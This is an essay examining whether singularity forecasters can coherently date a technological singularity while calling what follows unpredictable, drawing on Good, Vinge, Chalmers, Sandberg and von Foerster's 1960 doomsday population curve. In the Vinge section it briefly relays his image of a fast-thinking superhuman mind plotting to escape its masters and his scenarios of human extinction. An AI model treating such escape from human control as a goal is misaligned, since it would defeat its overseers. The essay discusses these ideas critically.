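# Forecasting past the technological singularity: can a trend be extended beyond the point where prediction is said to fail?

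## What a technological singularity is, and what the objection says

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by minds smarter than human ones, transforms human affairs so much that earlier models of the world stop applying. People who expect one often argue from trends, such as computers getting faster and major inventions following each other at shorter intervals. They extrapolate these trends, meaning they extend them beyond the range of the data, to arrive at a date. Many of them say that nobody can foresee what lies beyond that date, but also predict that progress will be faster still, that disease will end, or that humanity may die out. The objection is that nobody can consistently do all three. It is partly right, and how far depends on what a given writer means by "singularity" and "unpredictable".

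### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who worked on early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

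The remark is one sentence in a memoir of nearly fifty pages, and it doesn't mention a date, machines or prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the term, Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds. The remark does make a claim about what comes afterwards, but only that human affairs as we know them would end.

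Ulam does discuss von Neumann's forecasting a page later. Von Neumann knew history in great detail and, Ulam thought, formed his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation" of it. This term also comes from mathematics, where analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined but cannot pass through a singularity. It can often go around one in the complex plane, which a forecast moving through time cannot do. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he expected almost immediately afterward never came. This is a friend's recollection and proves little, but extrapolation tends to have similarly mixed results.

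The version with machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

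*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument in three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon after that there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that there will be superintelligence. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field; Chalmers's standard is one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban stops people or machines from building what they can. The argument does not depend on extrapolating a trend, and Chalmers distrusted forecasts from hardware trends because he thought software was the bottleneck. He set the timescale for the first premise at "within centuries".

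### The mathematical point and the black hole

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite or well-defined value. For example, 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, interprets the infinities in growth models in this sense and compares them with the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where each theory stops applying. Near such a point, some factor that the modeller left out probably starts to matter, or a different kind of growth takes over. He therefore thinks that a growth model shouldn't be rejected merely because its formula goes to infinity somewhere. It would be equally mistaken to treat the infinity as a forecast.

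The other image is the black hole. In general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite, and around it an event horizon, a boundary that no light or other signal can escape. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the technological term comes from black holes rather than from mathematics, and that the horizon explains it best, because we cannot foresee what follows a singularity, just as we cannot see into a black hole.

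The comparison between a technological singularity and a black hole's event horizon is weaker than it looks. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, but physicists can still calculate much of what happens to an object that falls through, until it nears the centre, where the theory fails. Prediction is therefore possible without observation, which is how all forecasting works, since no one can observe the future in advance.

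### Three kinds of growth, and year five

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every two years goes from 1 to 8 in six years and to about a million billion in a century, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the formula goes to infinity at a finite date. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives the example 1/(1 − t), which equals 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula has no value at t = 1. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. Its early part is very hard to distinguish from an exponential, but growth later slows and the curve levels off.

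Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic depends on how strongly the quantity feeds back on itself. Suppose knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Some economists choose equations that exclude this case because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg replies that a model can be accurate about the present and near future without holding forever. Physical expansion, at least, cannot stay exponential, because the volume of space that anyone can reach, even at the speed of light, grows only with the cube of time.

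A hyperbolic formula gives a date for the singularity directly, whereas with an exponential one the forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve crosses it. Walsh observes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, in which case their technological singularity is not a mathematical one. He adds that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

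There is a small example in which all of this is easy to see. Chalmers takes it from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work that chip designers put in, and that the designers are now machines running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

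2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, a total that gets arbitrarily close to four but never reaches it. The rule gives a date for every doubling, and all the dates fall before the end of year four. It gives no speed for year five. Predicting an infinite speed, a plateau or a collapse would require an assumption that isn't part of the rule.

The rule must also fail before the four years are up. The machines would have to design and manufacture a chip in two minutes for the twentieth doubling, and in about a tenth of a second for the thirtieth. Chalmers accepts that physical limits prevent the process from continuing indefinitely, but he argues that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so machines could far surpass brains before the process stopped. That may well be so, but the argument rests on the physics of computation and doesn't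 depend on the halving rule.

In a companion case, Walsh supposes that each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the last. Even after infinitely many generations, the system never exceeds double its original intelligence. If both rules apply, infinitely many improvements fit into four years, but together they still can't take the system past that limit.

### Nine meanings of one word

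Sandberg counted nine uses of "technological singularity" in the literature. Five concern growth and its causes: accelerating change in general, technology that speeds up the making of better technology, Good's intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence by any route, and literally infinite progress, which few if any people find plausible. Three concern a change of regime: a transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by rising complexity, and the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where change begins to slow. The only one about foresight is the prediction horizon, the point in time beyond which a given observer can no longer make useful forecasts.

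Sandberg sees three main groupings of ideas about the singularity (accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon), much as Nick Bostrom did in 1998, and notes that many writers, including Vinge, combine them. Historical data on growth can count for or against accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A writer who shows a growth curve and then claims that nobody can predict what follows has therefore given evidence only for the growth.

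### The objection, step by step

Yudkowsky came close to stating the objection in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each of the three groupings a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim", and argued that the core claims support each other while the strong ones tend to contradict each other. His example was someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. That person contradicts both the view that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind and the view that such minds would make progress run faster than the old trend.

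Spelled out, the objection runs as follows.

1. Present trends show roughly when the singularity will arrive. This is the date claim.
2. Nobody can know anything in advance about the world after the singularity. This is the unpredictability claim in its strong form.
3. After the singularity, progress will be faster still, or people will be much better off, or there will be no people. Any statement of this sort, about what the later world will be like, is a content claim.
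4. Whoever asserts a content claim professes to know something about the world after the singularity.
5. If step 2 is true, nobody knows any such thing.
6. So whoever accepts step 2 must give up step 3, or else weaken step 2.

This argument does not depend on the date claim. It is coherent to extend a trend up to the point where extrapolation fails, just as a driver can see where a fog bank begins without seeing anything inside it. The halving rule, for example, gives a definite boundary at year four and no values after it. A date claim may still be false. By Chalmers's account, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Those forecasts were bad, or at least early, but they were coherent.

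Steps 2 and 3 conflict, although "nobody can know what comes after" and "progress will be faster after" could both be true if the second were a lucky guess. The conflict arises when someone asserts both and claims to have grounds for the second.

"Progress will be faster still" describes the future world even though it names no inventions or events, because it gives the later rate of change and rules out stagnation and collapse. Such a claim can be quite specific. The economist Robin Hanson, in work that Sandberg summarises, fitted past world output with three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. He suggested that another mode might come fairly soon, and his separate model of an economy with machine intelligence has doubling times of months. Whether or not he is right, Hanson is consistent, because he extends a pattern seen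 across earlier transitions and does not say that prediction fails at the next one.

"Humanity may not survive" is harder to classify because "may" can be read in two ways. If it means only that extinction is possible for all anyone knows, the claim is compatible with total ignorance and gives no reason to act. But people who give the warning normally mean that extinction is likely enough to worry about. That ranks one outcome above others, so it is a content claim. The same is true of hopes. Chalmers lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers, and he wants people to ask whether they can influence the result. This advice makes sense only if some present actions make some later outcomes more probable. He can give it without contradiction because he uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion,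 and treats unpredictable consequences as a separate, looser sense of the word.

A writer who wants to keep the content claims can instead adopt the weak form of the unpredictability claim, that less can be known about the world after the singularity than about ordinary futures. The weak form allows content claims if they are made with less confidence. But the writer can no longer answer awkward questions with "nobody can know", and must give some reason why each content claim can still be made when so many others cannot. Ordinary futures are also hard to predict. Sandberg found few models of future predictability and was not surprised, given how weak human experts usually are at long-term forecasting even without singularities.

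### Whether "unpredictable" is itself a prediction

The strong form of the objection seems to refute itself, because if we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, we cannot know that it will be unpredictable.

"Nobody today can forecast the world after the singularity" is a claim about today's forecasters and their evidence, just as "nobody can tell when this atom will decay" is a claim about what physicists can work out beforehand. It need not describe the later world at all, and recognizing this resolves most of the puzzle. The problem returns when writers move from "we cannot foresee it" to "it will be strange". In Yudkowsky's summary of the school he associates with Vinge, the core claim is that the future will be far weirder than most science fiction, and the strong claim is that it is absolutely unpredictable. If "weirder" describes how that world will be, the strong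 claim leaves no grounds for the core one, because an absolutely unpredictable future could turn out to be ordinary.

One can calculate a limit on prediction, called a prediction horizon, and announce it in advance without paradox. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which the quantity of a product on sale sets its price, which in turn sets the quantity that producers supply in the next round. Depending on the supply and demand curves, the market either settles down or becomes chaotic, and in a chaotic market small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at one per cent and doubles each round, after seven rounds it is larger than the quantity being forecast. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately would add only about ten rounds.

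But Hamacher's equations still hold after the horizon. An economist who can no longer predict the price in round thirty still knows how prices form and roughly what range they move in, so this is the weak form of unpredictability. A technological singularity is by definition a point where earlier models stop applying. Calculating a horizon there would require a model that still applies afterward, and that model would itself provide some knowledge of what comes after. A forecaster who lacks such a model has not shown that no one can know what comes after. The strong form therefore needs another argument, and the usual one is that predicting a mind takes a mind at least as good.

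## The population curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In their *Science* article *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity in late 2026. That famous date has passed, with a little over eight billion people on Earth. Because the forecast doesn't involve superhuman minds, it is a fairly clean test of what a forecaster can learn from a trend that runs to infinity.

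### The paper and its date

Biologists usually assume that competition slows a population's growth as it gets larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food and space, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors suspected that humans were different because they communicate. People form coalitions, and a large coalition may be better than a small one at growing food and fighting disease. In that case, the growth rate per person would rise with the population.

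They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed merely to repeat one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99,

where N is the population and τ (tau) is the number of years left until 2026.87. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7 per cent. The authors put the margin of error on the date at 5.5 years either way, so the infinity could fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032.

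That margin is too wide to support a prediction of a specific Friday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the choice of day was a joke. However, the fit does give a date around then, since IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The paper does not explain the coincidence.

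It is harder to tell how much of the rest was a joke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and the historian Alan MacEachern searched von Foerster's archived papers to find out what he had meant by the article. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports that a draft had humanity "choke" to death in 2026, while the published version has our great-great-grandchildren "squeezed to death", a funnier phrase. Von Foerster defended the article against critical letters with apparent seriousness and never wrote about human population again.

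The paper is more careful than its title. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia, and the last page discusses how to prevent that growth. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The paper therefore uses a conditional forecast to argue for changing the growth trend on which the forecast depends.

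### Why the formula reaches infinity

Let a be the population's growth rate, so that

dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues let a rise with the population instead, as some power of N, and the power came out so close to 1 that a was nearly proportional to N. With c as the constant of proportionality, the equation becomes

dN/dt = cN².

If a population N grows at the rate cN², then by the chain rule its reciprocal, 1/N, changes at the rate −(1/N²) × cN² = −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero in a finite time, at which point N is infinite.

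The waiting time is just as simple. If the population is now N₁, the line starts at 1/N₁ and falls by c a year, so it reaches zero after 1/(cN₁) years. But cN₁ is the present growth rate. Under the square law, then, the number of years left is one divided by the growth rate. A population growing at 2 per cent a year has fifty years to go. After twenty-five of them it has doubled and is growing at 4 per cent, which leaves twenty-five more, and so on. Each doubling uses up half the remaining time, exactly as in the halving rule for computer chips. (The 1960 paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left. Its own equation gives about 0.50, a slip that doesn't affect the date.)

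Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that von Foerster designed the equation to produce this outcome and then matched it to the data. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports this as one of his general lessons, that how people build a model determines in advance which results it can give. He is half right. Any growth rate that rises as a power of the population makes growth hyperbolic, so von Foerster and his co-authors had assumed a doomsday before they looked at any estimates. But its date depended on the data. If growth had barely sped up as numbers rose, the same procedure would have put the infinity thousands of years away.

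### How long the curve held

The published constants give a population for the start of any year before the infinity. The actual figures beside them are rounded.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | nearly 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Although the formula was a joke, it predicted population growth very well for a long time. *Science* returned to it in October 2026 with an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), Birchenall found that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that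 the real population fell behind the curve only around 1993. The gap then widened very quickly. Shendruk calculates from the formula in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016.

The trend had broken long before 1993. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, IBTimes UK reports, and then declined. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The formula gives growth of only about 1.6 per cent for 1963, so for a couple of decades the population grew faster than the formula predicted and rose above the curve, even as its growth rate fell. From about 1984 the formula required growth faster than the 1963 record, and by 1993 the curve had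 caught up with the actual population. Checking the formula against total population would therefore have seemed to confirm it for thirty years after the mechanism behind it had stopped working. Checking it against growth rates would have exposed the problem much earlier.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot defended at length the assumption that technology would keep pace with population growth. They called this the principle of "adequate technology", noted that it had held for over a hundred generations, and expected it to hold for three more. Technology mostly did keep pace. But they hardly discussed the assumption that failed, which was that people would go on having as many children even as they got better at keeping them alive. Fertility fell with contraception, city life, and women's education and employment, none of which is a variable in the formula.

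They also argued that the extrapolation was safe because Doomsday lay only 4 percent beyond the last data point, relative to the two thousand years that the data covered. This is correct in calendar time, but the relevant measure for the formula is doublings. The curve doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958 and infinitely many times between 1958 and late 2026, so almost all of it lay outside the data.

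The margin of error measured how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the date if the formula kept holding, but not the chance that it would stop holding. Even if we move the date to 2032, the late end of the margin, and leave the other constants alone, the formula gives about 22 billion people for 2024.

Birchenall's diagnosis is that von Foerster took the demographic conditions of his own period for permanent features of the world. His example is an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates from the growth that followed the invention of farming and concludes that the population will reach its present size by the year 1000. He ends with a mock prophecy of his own, in which the whole world shrinks as Japan does now, by 0.77 per cent a year, and the last people are gone by Tuesday 5 May 3108. (At a steady 0.77 per cent about two million people would still be alive on that day, so the date must depend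 on some further assumption. This rather helps his point.)

### A forecast or a warning about the model

People read a date like 2026.87 either as a forecast that something enormous will happen around then or as a sign that the formula must fail before then.

The formula itself makes it easy to argue for treating the infinity as a warning. From about May 2025, it has the population doubling in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. About an hour before the infinity, there is one person for every square foot of land on Earth. Anyone could have done this arithmetic in 1960 and known for certain that the growth law would fail by May 2025 at the latest. The law actually failed in the 1960s, some sixty years before its infinity, and nothing in the curve indicated that it would fail so early.

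The same arithmetic refutes the paper's claim that people would be squeezed to death. In May 2025, when the formula becomes biologically impossible, it gives about 120 billion people, or some 2,300 per square mile of land, which is less crowded than Bangladesh is today. The claim depends on following the curve through its final year, when it could not apply.

Extended backwards, the formula gives a population of one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, which is far more than any estimate of the age of the universe. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" readily admits that this is absurd and explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The paper could have applied the same reasoning to the infinite population it predicts for 2026.

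Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, find two readings of the infinity in the later literature. They quote Roger Koppl and colleagues, for whom a singularity marks "the point at which our model no longer applies" and the world after a technological one "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether". That position is consistent because it claims only that the regime changes. Other writers take the infinity as a sign of a coming technological transition and describe the civilisations that would follow. Bellina and colleagues regard this as closer to philosophical speculation, since nothing in the data shows that the growth will continue.

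Bellina and colleagues also object that the square law reaches infinity only if growth is continuous. If the population N is instead updated once a year by adding N²/179 billion, a population of 179 billion grows to 2 times that figure after one year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million times in the following years. These numbers are preposterous, but they are all finite, and there is one for every future year. They think real systems are closer to this stepwise version, and they conclude that the date of the infinity has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow. The formula's failure to give a value for 2027 is therefore partly an artefact of treating time as continuous. The stepwise version does give one, but nobody should believe that value, because the calculation leaves out everything that limits growth.

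### Later curves with nearby dates

Other researchers have since found hyperbolas in quite different data, with infinities suspiciously close to von Foerster's. The physicist Alexander Panov drew up a list of about twenty turning points in the history of life and civilisation, beginning with the origin of life and including the Cambrian explosion. A second list, by Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, has 27 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. For each list, researchers including Panov and the social scientist Andrey Korotayev took the gap between one event and the next and turned it into a rate, so that a gap of fifty years counts as 0.02 events a year. Bellina and colleagues give the fitted curves as

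Panov's list: 1.886 / (2027 − t) events a year,

Modis and Kurzweil's list: 2.054 / (2029 − t) events a year,

where t is the calendar year.

These formulas are easy to check against the present. The curve for Panov's list predicts a turning point about every six months at the start of 2026, and more often after that. Even someone who counts artificial intelligence as a transition on the scale of the Cambrian explosion would struggle to name a second one from the same year. The curve for the other list predicts about one milestone a year in late 2026, which is not much easier to defend. Historians may recognise the milestones later, but in that case the curve can't be tested while its forecast is still useful.

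Panov and Korotayev illustrate the two readings. Panov thinks that what comes after the date can be described, and has written about "post-singular" evolution and civilisations. Korotayev expects growth to slow down before it reaches infinity. World population fits Korotayev's view better, although its growth slowed so early that the date was useless for predicting when the slowdown would come. Korotayev's record with dates is no better than anyone else's. His fit to world output per head reached infinity in 2005, which was close enough to the financial crisis of 2008 to look impressive, but Bellina and colleagues attributed the match to coincidence.

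Bellina and colleagues argue that a reliable estimate of the date is almost impossible, because the errors are large and the fitted year can shift substantially with the last observation included. Their own fits, on updated data, gave different years from earlier work. To illustrate the problem, they cite a passage in the 1960 paper, which they misread as saying that Charlemagne would have expected the infinity 300 years after his own time, and Napoleon 30 years after his. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to *within* 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They meant this as praise for the formula, whose estimates seemed to converge as data came in.

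The predicted date has kept changing since. Under the rule that the time left equals one divided by the growth rate, growth of 2.3 per cent in 1963 leaves about 43 years, which puts infinity around 2006. The population then doubled from about three billion in 1960 to about six billion in 2000. Under the square law, a doubling uses up half the remaining time, so infinity would be another forty years away, in 2040. The same law fitted to the figures for 2000 and 2024 reaches infinity around 2090. Over the last sixty years, these rough estimates have moved later by more than sixty years. A fit to two thousand years of data would move less, because the early estimates constrain it, but it would also give a later date.

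Kendiukhov (2020) also applies the square law to AI in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. He assumes that AI improves exponentially while humans do the engineering, and that it takes over their job once it matches them. Its growth rate is then proportional to its level, which gives dA/dt = kA², the same equation as for population. If AI starts at a hundredth of human level and doubles every eighteen months, it catches up in ten years and then reaches infinity in just over two more. Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration. He also shows that AI never reaches infinity if its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of its level, and that the present trend cannot be used to determine which rule will apply after the handover. The infinity therefore again depends on the modeller's choice of equation, and in this case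 there are no data from the period the equation is meant to describe.

Kendiukhov says explicitly that the model is meant to predict when the singularity comes, not what any quantity will be when it does. That is a fair description of what a hyperbola can do. He adds that the transition would make further forecasts impossible, but this does not follow, and the population case is a counterexample. The United Nations' 2024 projections, summarised by IBTimes UK, show the world's population growing from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then declining slightly by 2100. These projections may well turn out wrong, as demographers' projections did in the 1960s. But demographers can make them for decades after the date when von Foerster's curve reaches infinity, because they work from births, deaths and ages instead of his curve.

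## Vernor Vinge's "opaque wall" across the future

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, thought that forecasters trying to see past a technological singularity would have no data as dependable as the births and deaths that demographers use, because beings smarter than the forecasters would be driving events.

Vinge first published this idea in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the piece's best-known lines in its entry *Singularity*. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar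 future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

### From hardware trends to a date

Ten years later Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in Ohio, and it is the first invited paper in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). He describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers may "wake up", large networks may do so together with their users, people may become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists may find ways to improve the brain.

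Vinge counts the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it looks because the first three depend largely on better hardware. In notes from 2003, which accompany the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be less likely to succeed.

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and, to fix that deadline, added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

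The range is close to what specialists were guessing at the time. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of a human brain, or 2002 to 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows tenfold about every five years, so the smaller gap would close by about 2007 and the larger one around 2042.

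In the second case, Vinge thought the hardware curves would level off early in the 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that keeps them rising. He thought the singularity might then never come, rather than simply being delayed until 2042. So the trend gives a date only if machines keep getting better at design, which is a good part of what he was trying to predict.

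In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge said that exponential growth in hardware had to continue at least long enough to create our successors. His date claim is coherent because he extrapolated the trend only up to the point where he thought extrapolation fails. He called his date range reasonable in 2003 and kept to it in 2010. He died in March 2024, and the range still has about four years left.

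### Why the old models would fail

Vinge defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". In a revised text of the essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he changed "our models" to "our old models". The change matters a little because the strong form of the unpredictability claim follows if people must discard every model, but if they must discard only the old ones, somebody might find new ones. Vinge never lists the models he has in mind, so readers have to infer them from his reasons for expecting them to fail.

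Vinge's favourite comparison is with animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection because they have to try things out in the world, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He argues that machines running such trials faster still would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He admits that he has only analogies for what happens a month or two after the singularity, and the one he gives is the rise of humankind. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for a later talk, he uses a more extreme comparison, saying that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

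The comparison supports the weak form of the unpredictability claim better than the strong one. If the rise of humankind is a good guide, we can infer a fair amount from it, because humans changed the world far faster than anything before them, took most of the good land, wiped out many species and kept others for food. If it is a bad guide, it gives no reason to expect a wall. Flatworms also don't make forecasts, so their ignorance of opera is little evidence of how well a forecaster who knows that smarter minds are coming would do.

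In a panel discussion at the same symposium, the moderator asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. According to NASA's transcript, Vinge answered that the makers would not understand what they had made, but that this is largely true of anyone who has children. His comparison weakens the idea of an opaque wall, because parents can predict some things about a child they don't understand, such as that she will learn to talk and will probably outlive them.

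The essay's more serious reason is a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent one running very fast. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters, and so has a year to plan for every half minute of theirs. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would get out. "Strong superhumanity" would mean a better mind as well as a faster one. Vinge doubts, for example, that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years.

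A weakly superhuman mind would upset everyone's forecasts of timing, but its motives and ideas would be of a familiar sort. Only strong superhumanity gives much reason to think that human models would fail. Yet Vinge gets his date from the hardware trend, which measures speed, and by his own example of the dog, speed does not turn a lesser mind into a better one. The trend can therefore date at most the arrival of weak superhumanity, while the wall depends on the strong kind. To get from one to the other, Vinge only asserts that once machines match humans there is "little doubt" that people can build more intelligent ones shortly thereafter. He may be right, and he notes that a cleverly rewired dog might be another matter, but the hardware trend does not show that he is.

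The image of the wall comes from Vinge's own field, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to tell specific stories about what technology will do. They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Vinge says that they increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future", as careful extrapolation led them to something unknowable that would arrive soon.

Vinge ran into the wall himself in the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee that scientists raise to human intelligence by linking it to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. In a 1987 collection of his stories, Vinge recalled that he tried something of the kind and that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, rejected it. Campbell wrote to him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

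The difficulty writers have in imagining a future beyond Vinge's wall is good evidence about fiction, but forecasting requires much less detail. A novelist has to supply a character's plans, jokes and reasons, and nobody can write down thoughts that are beyond them, just as a weak chess player can't write down a champion's moves. A forecaster who couldn't write a page of a superhuman engineer's notebook might still predict that the engineer's bridges will be longer than ours.

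### What Vinge foresees beyond the wall

Vinge spends much of the essay on what lies behind the wall. He sees no problem with this, because he thinks our "best guesses" about the later world come from thinking about strong superhumanity. But in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of past predictions, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". The two statements conflict, because a best guess needs some grounds.

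None of his guesses extends the hardware curve past the singularity. Each does need some other regularity to hold there. (Several critics challenged him on his picture of the singularity in 1998, and he replied.)

Vinge claims that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that developments people expected in a million years will probably happen in the next century. This assumes that more intelligence makes progress faster, a rule he infers from only one past case, the rise of humans. He never says that this rule will fail, and his argument needs it to hold throughout the singularity. He does describe the change as "a throwing away of all the previous rules", but he cannot mean this literally if this rule is to survive.

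Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He is relying on how digital machines work, since people were already copying files and linking computers in 1993, and nothing in the essay implies that copying will stop working. But a mind that can merge with others may choose not to. Vinge calls these behaviors "essential features" of the singularity, so he is predicting what beings with unknown motives will choose, and after the dog example it is hard to see how he could know.

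Vinge also thinks that a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who lives indefinitely must grow into something else. This is a guess about human psychology. It doesn't follow from the brain's finite size, since even a 100-bit memory going through a billion states a second could run for some forty trillion years before having to repeat a state. The guess could still hold after the singularity, though, because it is about minds that the singularity hasn't changed.

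Vinge bases his claim about good and evil on his claim that minds will merge. He says the classical frame of good and evil assumes separate, unchanging minds with only slow links between them, so it won't fit minds that merge. This is a reason to discard one particular model, and it is exactly as strong as the claim about merging. But he also says that the new world fits a larger tradition of change and cooperation, perhaps older than life itself, and that some notions of ethics would still apply. One candidate is a rule he attributes to I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Here he extends a trend past the singularity without explaining why cooperation should outlast the other rules.

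Vinge is more cautious about extinction. He calls it one possibility, which is compatible with knowing nothing about the new era. But he also says the era could be "pretty bad", and he describes a fate that he finds scarier than extinction. Superhuman systems would still have plenty of uses for components about as clever as a person. Some might do nothing but process signals, and others might be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. This forecast assumes that builders will follow the economic habit of using parts no better than the job requires. That habit may well outlast human builders, but it is the kind of rule that Vinge says people will have to throw away, and he gives no reason for exempting it.

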